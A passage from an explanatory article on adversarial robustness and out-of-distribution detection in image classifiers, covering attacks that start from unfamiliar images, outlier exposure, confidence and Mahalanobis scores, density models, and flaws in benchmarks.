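2. **Label histogram.** Count how often the classifier assigns each label before the attack, then break the counts down by recorded class. In the invented example, this would immediately reveal the 600 ships. If the counts are even but nearly all cats receive the number for "deer", the class order is probably wrong. If almost every familiar photograph gets the same label, the pixel scale or the weights are more likely to blame.

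3. **Zero-perturbation baseline.** Run the complete evaluation with a budget of zero. Untargeted success should equal the error rate on unaltered images, and target success should equal the share of images that already have the target label. The label-change rate should be exactly zero. If it isn't, the software treats original and attacked images differently, perhaps by resizing or rounding only one of them, or the classifier itself is random.

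4. **Random noise of equal size.** Replace the attack with noise and count the changed labels. If the attack moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, the noise should do the same, with a random sign for each pixel. Noise spread evenly between the two limits has only about 58% of that size, measured as a root mean square. One draw per image shows how often labels change by chance. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying 10,000 or more draws per image, which is a crude attack in its own right. If it finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is probably faulty.

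5. **In-distribution control.** Run the same attack, with the same code and budget, on the classifier's own test images. Pintor and colleagues reduced an ordinary, undefended network to a robust accuracy of 0% with PGD, so a similar network that seems to resist the attack on familiar photographs is a reason to suspect the attack. If the attack works on those photographs but rarely changes the labels of digits, the difference is more likely to come from the digits, though saturation on the digits alone is still possible. Repeating the test with a logit-based loss would help to tell the two apart.

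## What does an attack that starts from another dataset's images show?

An unnoticed dataset mismatch spoils an attack evaluation, but researchers can also create a mismatch on purpose. They start attacks from unfamiliar images to test whether a network that resists attacks on its own test images also resists these. Sehwag and colleagues ran this experiment on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist attacks.

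### Choosing a target when no label is correct

Sehwag and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier output one chosen label. These are harder than untargeted attacks, which need only a wrong label. They also avoid a problem with images that have no correct label. Any label the classifier gives such an image is already wrong, so an untargeted attack would succeed without changing the image.

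The target was either a label drawn at random from all those except the network's current prediction, or the label with the lowest softmax output. Both differ from the current prediction, so an attack that leaves the image unchanged scores zero.

The comparison with familiar images is slightly uneven because an attack on those images counts as a success even when it corrects the network's mistake. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the random target is the correct label for one in nine of those. This can add at most 1.4 percentage points to the attack's success rate.

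Using a target class also reduces the problem of vanishing gradients, because the coefficient on that class's logit is close to −1 whenever the network gives the class almost no probability.

### Results on defended networks

Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the target success rate rose quickly to 100% from both familiar and unfamiliar images. The table shows three defended networks, two trained adversarially and one trained with a method that comes with a mathematical proof of robustness. All figures are target success rates for random targets, using projected gradient descent. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 network, and by up to 0.3 and 0.1 for the digit networks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

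| Starting images | CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training | Digit network, adversarial training | Digit network, proven robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 1.5% (own images) | 0.6% (own images) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 22.9% (own images) | 97.6% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9% | 97.2% | 72.1% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% | 99.3% | 68.7% |
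| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 100% | 79.0% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, attacks starting from ImageNet photographs succeeded about twice as often as attacks starting from CIFAR-10 test images, and attacks starting from noise succeeded almost four times as often. The defence still helped on the ImageNet photographs, since without it the attack would have succeeded every time. The adversarially trained digit network lost nearly all its resistance when attacks started from anything other than a digit.

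Each image has nine possible targets and the target is chosen at random, so multiplying the success rate by nine estimates how many labels the attack could reach from an image on average. The 22.9% success rate for CIFAR-10 photographs corresponds to about two labels. The attack could reach about four from an ImageNet photograph, about eight from noise, and fewer than one from a digit.

The MNIST digits were much harder to manipulate on the CIFAR-10 network than the photographs it was trained to recognise, so unfamiliar images are not always easier to manipulate. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the structure of MNIST images is responsible, but they don't test this. A second attack, with a loss based on the logits, gave almost the same rate (5.7%), so the choice of loss probably isn't the reason.

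The same kind of attack also got past detectors meant to reject unfamiliar images and fooled a commercial content-moderation service.

### What robust training and certificates cover

Adversarial training looks for the worst allowed change to each training image and adjusts the weights to keep the correct label there. In the standard form, it minimises the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ within the budget,

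where x is a training image and y its label. The hope is that this also protects the neighbourhoods of new images from the same source. Nothing in the formula refers to ImageNet photographs in a digit network, or to noise.

The third network in the table used a method from Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Their method provides a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's label for a particular image. Calculating every list of logits that the allowed changes could produce is too expensive for networks of this size. Wong and Kolter instead enclose all those lists in a larger, simpler region, and calculate a lower bound on

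z_label − z_other

within it, for every other class. If the bound is positive each time, the current label stays on top everywhere in the region and so for every allowed change. Because the region is too large, the method may fail to certify an image that is actually safe, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

Wong and Kolter proved that, for a budget of 0.1, their digit network's error rate on MNIST test images stays below 5.8% under any attack. The 0.6% that Sehwag and colleagues measured on digits is consistent with this. So is the 72.1% for attacks starting from ImageNet images, because the proof covers only the neighbourhoods of certain digits, not photographs.

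One can also calculate a certificate for an unfamiliar image, but Wong and Kolter note that the network may still be predicting the wrong class. A certified "7" on a picture of a frog would mean only that small changes to the picture cannot change the wrong label.

Even so, a system could use this as a defence by trying to certify each image it receives and rejecting those it can't. If an attack changes an ImageNet photograph's label by moving each pixel by at most 0.1, the original photograph lies within 0.1 of the altered one and has a different label. The altered image can't be certified at that budget, so the system would reject it. The system would reject fewer than 5.8% of ordinary test digits. But it would accept any unaltered photograph with a stable wrong label, and an attacker willing to make larger changes could look for an altered image whose wrong label is stable.

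The CIFAR-10 network with proven robustness is a weaker test because Sehwag and colleagues attacked it with a budget of 8/255, four times the 2/255 used in its training. Training at 8/255 would have left it only 27.1% accurate. The attacks reached their target class 15.1% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 images and 23.4% of the time when they started from ImageNet images.

### How much comes from weakly held labels

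Ozbulak and colleagues found that labels tend to be easier to change when a second label is almost as likely. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was less confident on unfamiliar photographs, and especially on noise, than on CIFAR-10 test images. This lower confidence in the starting labels may explain part of the gap in success rates.

The least likely label gives some idea of how large that part is. In an invented example with ten labels, an attack can close any logit gap smaller than 4. For a familiar photograph, two of the other nine labels are less than 4 below the top label, and for an unfamiliar photograph, four are. An attack with a random target therefore succeeds 22% of the time on the familiar photograph and 44% on the unfamiliar one. The least likely label is 8 below the top label for both photographs, so an attack that targets it fails on both.

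This resembles the result for ImageNet. When the target was the least likely label, the success rate on the CIFAR-10 network fell to 5.1% for attacks starting from CIFAR-10 images and 4.9% for attacks starting from ImageNet images. The next table adds the other starting images and a budget of 16/255, twice the budget used in training.

| Starting images | Least likely target, 8/255 | Random target, 16/255 | Least likely target, 16/255 |
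|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (own images) | 5.1% | 65.6% | 48.6% |
| MNIST digits | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 4.9% | 83.8% | 53.9% |
| Internet photographs | 12.2% | 83.9% | 63.7% |
| VOC12 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 7.1% | 100% | 100% |

For ImageNet, most of the gap seems to come from labels that the classifier already ranked close to its top choice. At 16/255, the difference from familiar images was 18 points with random targets but only 5 with the least likely label. VOC12 and internet photographs don't follow this pattern. At 8/255, attacks from either dataset reached the least likely label more than twice as often as attacks from familiar images. At 16/255, the gap for VOC12 was about 25 points with either kind of target.

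The choice of target can matter a lot when the attack starts from Gaussian noise. The attack succeeded 87.9% of the time with random targets but only 7.1% of the time with the least likely label, which rose to 100% when the budget doubled. Images of Gaussian noise look much alike, so the attack may have been able to reach the same eight of the nine possible targets from nearly all of them, and narrowly missed the same ninth. That would explain both the jump to 100% and why the success rate with random targets is close to eight ninths (88.9%).

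Low confidence in the original label can't be the main reason these attacks succeed on the digit networks. When attacks targeted the class the network rated least likely, they succeeded against the adversarially trained digit network 0.0% of the time from digits and 94.7% of the time from ImageNet images. For the network with proven robustness, the figures were 0.0% and 33.6%. The adversarially trained network had a mean confidence of 92% on noise, yet every attack from noise succeeded.

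A possible reason, which Sehwag and colleagues did not test, is that most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white. A network can ignore changes of up to 0.3 if it treats everything below the middle of the scale as black and everything above as white. A mid-grey pixel in a photograph can cross the middle with a much smaller change.

Targeting the least likely label doesn't fully isolate the effect of weak labels, because a lower top logit also narrows the gap between it and the target's logit. A more direct test would match familiar and unfamiliar images by this gap before attacking them. If the attack then succeeded equally often on both, the images' source would have no effect beyond its effect on the gap.

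### Adding a background class

Sehwag and colleagues tried to extend adversarial training to unfamiliar images by adding a "background" class for them. They trained the CIFAR-10 network on its usual photographs and on 5,000 images from one outside dataset, the same number as in each CIFAR-10 class. They altered both kinds of image during training so that the network would learn to classify outside images as background even under attack. Another version used four outside datasets, each with its own background class.

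An attack succeeded only if the classifier assigned the image to a chosen CIFAR-10 class rather than the background class. The table shows success rates for random targets at 8/255. The success rate for noise without a background class differs slightly from the 87.9% above.

| Outside images used in training | Attacked from ImageNet | From VOC12 | From internet photographs | From MNIST | From noise |
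|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 5.5% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 5.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 42.3% |
| MNIST | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 0% | 72.2% |
| All four | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The protection carried over unevenly to attacks from other kinds of images. Training on ImageNet photographs stopped every attack from noise, which the network had never seen in training, but about a third of attacks from VOC12 and internet photographs still succeeded. Training on internet photographs stopped almost all attacks from other internet photographs but gave no protection against attacks from VOC12. Training on MNIST gave little protection against attacks from anything except digits.

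Adding one outside dataset to the training data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1%, and adding all four lowered it by 3.1%. This training protected much less against larger perturbations. With all four datasets included, a perturbation budget of 16/255 raised the attack's success rate to 49.0% when it started from ImageNet images and 80.2% when it started from VOC12 images.

Sehwag and colleagues call robustness against all unfamiliar inputs the key remaining challenge. This is difficult in practice because developers have to guess what the classifier will receive, a problem Bendale and Boult raised about any "other" class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, tests a similar extra class without the adversarial training. It treats the result as a kind of upper limit on what is possible when developers already know and have labelled the outside images,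 which it calls a demanding assumption in practice.

### Later tests around unfamiliar images

No one seems to have replicated these experiments exactly, but later work with other networks supports the main finding. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds of robust training. They measured accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. They also altered images from several other datasets to raise the networks' confidence as far as the attack budget allowed, then recalculated the AUROC and averaged it over those datasets.

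| Images altered during training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Familiar | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| Unfamiliar | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Both | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Training on altered familiar images again gave partial protection around unfamiliar ones. The comparison slightly disadvantages that network, because the attack on unfamiliar images used twice the budget of its training. Protection also carried over from unfamiliar images to familiar ones. The network in the third row was trained on familiar images only in their unaltered form, yet it classified 52.3% of attacked ones correctly.

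The second row also shows a drop in AUROC on unaltered images, from 94.2% to 88.9%. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), a follow-up by members of the same group as Sehwag, also reports a trade-off between detecting unfamiliar images and resisting attacks. The size of the trade-off seems to depend on the kind of robustness. *RobustBench* (2020), a collection of robust networks, reports that those trained against changes of limited overall length detected unfamiliar images, when unaltered, about as well as ordinary networks did.

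Certificates can cover unfamiliar images too if training includes them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks to have provably low confidence throughout the neighbourhood of an outside image. Their method passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.4, the budget is 0.1, and a hidden unit computes

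h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

The first pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5, so h lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If the gap between two classes' logits is 2h − 1, it lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the confidence cannot exceed 69%. Training lowers this upper limit for outside images.

The guarantee was strong for some datasets that the network had not trained on and weak for others. For a digit classifier and a budget of 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that no attack could push the AUROC on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs below 99.4%. The guaranteed figure was 78.0% for Fashion-MNIST and only 3.3% for EMNIST letters, some of which look just like digits. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 0.01, the version they considered the best compromise had a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% against CIFAR-100 photographs, which is worse than chance. An ordinary network had no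 guarantee, and its AUROC fell to 13.0% under an actual attack.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that attacks can fail more easily around unfamiliar images, because all the units in a layer may be inactive there, which makes every gradient zero. To avoid overestimating robustness, the researchers needed several restarts and attacks built on other networks. The low success rates when starting from MNIST digits on the CIFAR-10 network could therefore be partly due to a weak attack.

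*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) offers the same kind of limit on confidence while keeping high accuracy and good detection of unaltered images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified methods still could not compete with adversarial training at the common budget of 8/255.

More recent defenses are designed to work without a large collection of outside images. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses training to defend against attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the trained network unchanged. They add random noise to 25 copies of each image, score every copy, and take the median. An image with a high median gets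 a bonus, which is larger when the scores vary less.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, attacks that raised the softmax confidence of unfamiliar images cut the AUROC to 57.8% at 2/255 and 3.8% at 8/255. With the noisy copies, the AUROC was 77.7% and 52.7%. The best version, which used a different underlying score, reached 58.8% at 8/255. At 8/255, the method therefore keeps the ranking from being almost completely reversed, but it separates the images only slightly better than chance.

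Adding more noise improves detection under attack but worsens it on unaltered images. With another underlying score, a small amount of noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images and 18.9% under the strongest attack, while four times as much gave 84.7% and 54.3%. These attacks targeted the underlying score and did not account for the noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack designed for the full method. It was slightly weaker, but they tested it with only five copies and a budget of 4/255.

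## Can a classifier be made to recognise images it was not trained for?

A classifier cannot correctly label an image whose class is not on its fixed list of labels, but developers can try to make it flag such images. They can train the network to have low confidence on them. They can also leave the network unchanged, compute a score from its outputs or features, and reject any image that scores too low.

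### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues added a second term to the training loss. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary labelled images and half of the blurred noise they also used for testing. Training then minimised

(1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · E[ maxₖ log pₖ(Z) ].

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss over N labelled images. In the second part, Z is a noise image, pₖ(Z) is its softmax output for class k, E is the average over noise images, and λ is a weight, set to 1. The second part is therefore the average logarithm of the confidence on noise. With ten classes, it is about −0.01 at 99% confidence and falls to its minimum of −2.30 when every class gets 10%.

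A network could learn to have low confidence on the noise images it has seen and still be confident on slightly different ones. To prevent this, Hein and colleagues developed a worst-case version called ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), which replaces the second part with

λ · E[ max over u of maxₖ log pₖ(u) ], where u differs from Z by at most 0.3 in each pixel.

Training uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent to search near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, then lowers the network's confidence on that image. This is like ordinary adversarial training, except that it starts from noise and aims for equal outputs for all classes instead of a correct label.

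The table shows mean confidence under ordinary training and the two new losses.

| Network | Images | Ordinary training | Noise loss | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
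| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Some of these gains are large, given that the networks were not trained on clothes, photographs or house numbers from other datasets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of digits, ACET cut the share of Fashion-MNIST images accepted from 12.1% to 0.3%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the share of house numbers accepted fell from 78.3% to 11.8%. The error rate on images from the networks' own datasets hardly changed, rising from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST and falling from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10.

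The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 did not change, and its AUROC stayed at about 85%. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the training images. This fits the shared-features explanation. A photograph of a fox has fur, ears and a natural background, all of which help a CIFAR-10 network recognise cats and dogs. Blurred noise has none of these features, so training on it does not teach the network to be less confident about images that have them.

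### Training on real outside images

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images from an additional dataset instead of noise. In outlier exposure, training minimises

average of L(f(x), y) over familiar images + α · average of L(f(x′), uniform) over outside images,

where the second loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and equal probabilities for all classes, and α is a weight. The network keeps its original label list, unlike the networks with a background class that Sehwag and colleagues trained. The hope is that low confidence on one varied collection of photographs will carry over to kinds of image that the collection doesn't contain.

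In a recent comparison in *AOE* (2026), outlier exposure gave a CIFAR-10 network an average AUROC of 94.8% on sets of similar photographs and 96.0% on very different images. With a CIFAR-100 network, it did worse on the very different images (81.4%) than on the similar photographs (88.3%), so less familiar images are not always easier to detect. Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a particular set of outside images, and the network may learn little about images that resemble neither those nor the familiar ones. *AOE* proposes adjusting the labels for the outside images, which raised the 81.4% to as much as 86.0%.

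Results for individual test sets suggest that even the high averages can be misleading. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, using a subset of ImageNet as the outside images. Its AUROC was 99.97% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs, but 90.6% on CIFAR-100. The outside images used in training shared no classes with Tiny ImageNet, but both sets came from ImageNet, so the network may have partly learned to recognise how ImageNet photographs look after shrinking. That would help much less with CIFAR-100.

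Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on pictures of the same ten classes with a changed appearance. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. A picture of a truck in an unusual style is unfamiliar in one sense, but most users would want the network to label it "truck" rather than give a low-confidence answer. Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test sets of new classes but not on MNIST, which they attribute to the difference between digits and photographs.

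### Scores and thresholds

Detectors that need no retraining use a trained classifier to compute a single score for each image. The simplest score is softmax confidence, which works partly because the features a network relies on are often smaller in magnitude for unfamiliar images.

Confidence ignores the overall level of the logits. In the first section's example, nine logits of 0 and one of 5 gave the same confidence as nine of −20 and one of −15. Another common score, the energy score, is

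log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

It is 5.1 for the first image and −14.9 for the second, so a threshold on it could accept the first image and reject the second. Thresholding the largest logit alone has a similar effect.

Other detectors use the features from the layer before the logits. The best-known one calculates the average feature list μ_c for each class c and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary within classes. The score for an image x with features e(x) is

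s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This distance measures each deviation relative to how much the features normally vary. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. An image that deviates from the class average by 10 in the first feature has a squared distance of 100/100 = 1. An image that deviates by only 5 in the second has a squared distance of 25/1 = 25, so it is much more unusual.

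*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows why pulling every image's features towards the nearest class can fail to improve such a score. AUROC depends on how often a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one. If a familiar image scores 0.80 and an unfamiliar one 0.70, raising the scores to 0.82 and 0.85 makes both images look more familiar but puts them in the wrong order. The change in AUROC is the share of such pairs that the adjustment corrects minus the share that it spoils. One adjustment that Wang and Xiao tuned on ImageNet improved AUROC on other images from the same validation data but lowered it on the other datasets they tried.

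### Why a density model can rate another dataset higher

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images without using labels. Some such models can calculate the density p(x) of an image x, which is high where images are common under the learned distribution. Rejecting images with low density may fail to detect unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may give SVHN house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs.

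A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, after shifting and scaling, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of an image's density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values, and half that sum averages 3,072/2 = 1,536. If another dataset has the same means but half the standard deviation, half the sum averages only 384. The second dataset's log-density is therefore about 1,152 higher, even though the model describes the first dataset perfectly.

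The density is highest at the centre, where every value is 0, but almost no images from the first dataset are there. Nearly all of them are at a distance close to 55 from the centre, while images from the second dataset are about 28 away. A test for unusually high or low density would therefore separate the two datasets easily. Li and colleagues caution that a "typical" image can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can lead to very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

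*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that the models it tested seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what the images show. It found that one simplified kind of model would assign higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, whatever parameter values it learned. The paper added that generative models can detect unfamiliar inputs with other measures or modified training. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the problem with house numbers using one such modification, outlier exposure.

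According to Li and colleagues, even a perfect density model wouldn't solve the problem, because the probability that an image comes from another source depends on the ratio

density of x in the other source / density of x in the training source.

A model of the training images gives only the denominator of this fraction. In one of their examples, familiar data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The fraction rises steadily with x, so the best rule is to reject large values. The true density of the familiar data has an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also gives low scores to very negative values, which are almost never unfamiliar here. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data around −10 has a higher AUROC, 92.1%, because it gives larger values lower scores.

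This also happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted one bell curve per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then replaced the measured covariance step by step with a generic one. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step.

### Results on far and near datasets

Most recent studies use OpenOOD, a collection of standard test sets divided into "near" and "far". Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the division for CIFAR depends on content. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects and animals. The far sets are MNIST, SVHN, textures and photographs of places.

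The table gives AUROCs for three quite different detectors, all with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset.

| Detector | MNIST (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (Park and colleagues) | 90.1% | 83.6% |
| Outlier exposure (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| CLIP with added texts (*TINS*) | 100.0% | 92.3% |

The last row comes from *TINS* (2026), which uses the image-text model CLIP. Detectors of this kind compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and with "negative" texts for things outside those classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, no MNIST digits passed, but 30.8% of CIFAR-100 photographs did. Another CLIP-based detector, in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), also reached 100% on MNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outside one, its AUROC was 84.2%, and 60.1% of the CIFAR-10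 photographs passed.

The best current detectors can thus reliably separate digits from CIFAR-10 photographs. But CLIP's training pictures very probably included digits, so its perfect score doesn't mean that a network trained only on CIFAR-10 could do the same. Photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 remain difficult to separate from them, even for CLIP.

Wang and Xiao compare softmax confidence with several newer scores on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One of these, Scale, rescales the network's features before calculating the score.

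| Outside images | Group | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Scale | Outside images accepted, Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (similar ImageNet classes) | Near | 72.1% | 77.4% | 67.7% |
| NINCO (hand-checked photographs) | Near | 80.0% | 85.4% | 51.8% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 84.9% | 94.0% | 28.2% |
| Textures | Far | 82.4% | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Far | 88.4% | 98.0% | 9.5% |

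The Scale method detects unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence does on every test set. The gain is 9 to 15 points on the far sets, whose images are very different from ImageNet's, but only about 5 points on the near sets, whose images are more similar. Even with Scale, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts more than half of the NINCO photographs.

The labels "near" and "far" are less informative for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. ImageNet's classes are so varied that OpenOOD grouped its outside datasets by how hard they were to detect, so near datasets are harder partly by definition. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists iNaturalist as a near dataset for ImageNet, although it is the easiest far dataset to detect in the table.

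### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores alone would not resolve the difficulty with similar images. A detector should determine whether an image comes from a different source, but feature-based detectors measure whether its features are unusual, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose. These properties often occur together, but an image can have one without the others.

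| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | A photograph that shows two ImageNet classes at once | A clear photograph of one class |
| Different source | An unfamiliar object that resembles no class | An unfamiliar object with the features of one class |

Confidence is misleading in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Li and colleagues tested the first kind of error with ImageNet photographs that people had marked as showing several classes. Networks had much lower confidence on these photographs than on other ImageNet images, although both sets come from the same source. The detectors separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. It is reasonable for a network to split its confidence between "desk" and "keyboard" when a picture shows both, but a confidence threshold may then reject the picture.

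Across 14 ImageNet networks and several outside datasets, scores based on the logits also wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar, on average, at the usual threshold.

Feature-based detectors fail when the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same features. In the earlier example, where the network gave images of dogs the same features as images of cats, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%. No other score computed from those features could have done much better.

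Li and colleagues measured how much of the error is of this kind by training the linear classifier described earlier, which learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call this classifier an oracle, and they count its errors as ones that no detector using those features can avoid. On a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, the oracle made such errors with all four ImageNet networks in their main test.

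The oracle still did much better than the Mahalanobis score, so the features contained useful information that the score didn't capture. Li and colleagues traced much of this gap to irrelevant features. A network may produce hundreds of features, of which only a few separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and differences in the others act as noise. When they kept only the directions that best separated the two groups, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find these directions. The 32 directions that worked best for one outside dataset made detection worse on images of textures and on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals.

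Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. This detected textures better with some networks but had no clear advantage on their other datasets. Both scores depend on the same features, so both fail to detect the dog images.

### Why detectors can still be useful

A score that measures the wrong property can still be useful if that property usually accompanies the right one. Scale rejected 90.5% of iNaturalist images while keeping 95% of ImageNet images, although its formula does not use any information about where an image came from. For someone who mostly needs to catch images like those from iNaturalist, this is much better than no filter.

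Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give theoretical reasons for optimism in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, written before Li and colleagues published their critique. They note that detection works reasonably well in practice, although earlier theory suggested that it should often be impossible. They therefore looked for conditions under which a detector can succeed after seeing only familiar data.

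Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a small error in separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even if the two never coincide, because any finite set of training examples fits too many possible boundaries. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

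The number of examples this takes varies between datasets and has no upper limit. If the familiar data also fit within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like this one.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the gap exists. Garov and Chaudhuri say it can arise when the data have different labels or styles, or in the features of a suitably trained network. MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs plausibly have such a gap. The dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues do not, at least in that network's features, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

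*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the objection matters in practice. It compares detectors that learn only from familiar data with a linear classifier that also learns from unfamiliar examples, much like the oracle. For a CIFAR-10 network given house numbers, the best detector had an AUROC of 99.9%, the same as the classifier. For most of the similar pairs of datasets, which consisted of documents and other text, the detectors were 2 to 10 points behind the classifier. In the hardest case, messages from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, they were 29 points behind. Measuring the wrong property therefore makes almost no difference to detection on very different images, but can make it much worse on similar inputs.

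Li and colleagues also point out that users often don't want unfamiliar images rejected. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the classifier should still diagnose its images, even though they come from a different source. A detector that perfectly recognised the change of source would reject them all.

### When the "outside" images aren't outside

Benchmark scores are only meaningful if the images treated as unfamiliar are unfamiliar to the classifier. While testing a detector on scanned documents, Balachandran found a case where they weren't. The familiar classes were types of document, and memos served as the unfamiliar class, but both the network's training data and the detector's set of familiar examples included memos.

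The detector switches off parts of the network, records how the network's internal representation of a document changes, and measures how unusual the changes are. Its AUROC was 32.6%, so it rated the memo as more familiar than the other document in about two thirds of pairs. This was correct, because the training data included memos. Balachandran then removed the memos, retrained the network and repeated the test.

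| Score | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes when parts are switched off | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier shown both groups | 100.0% | 98.5% |

Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the original network had not been trained on, raised the first score to 93.6% without retraining. Balachandran also retrained networks without three other types of document and repeated the procedure on newsgroup messages, retraining 35 networks in total.

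The last row of the table suggests a way to find such mistakes. A classifier given the labels easily separates a trained class, but detectors given only familiar data do badly on it. Balachandran flagged any test where the classifier scored at least 95% and the best detector below 65%. In image tests, this rule found 18 of 20 planted mistakes and wrongly flagged one of 32 correct tests.

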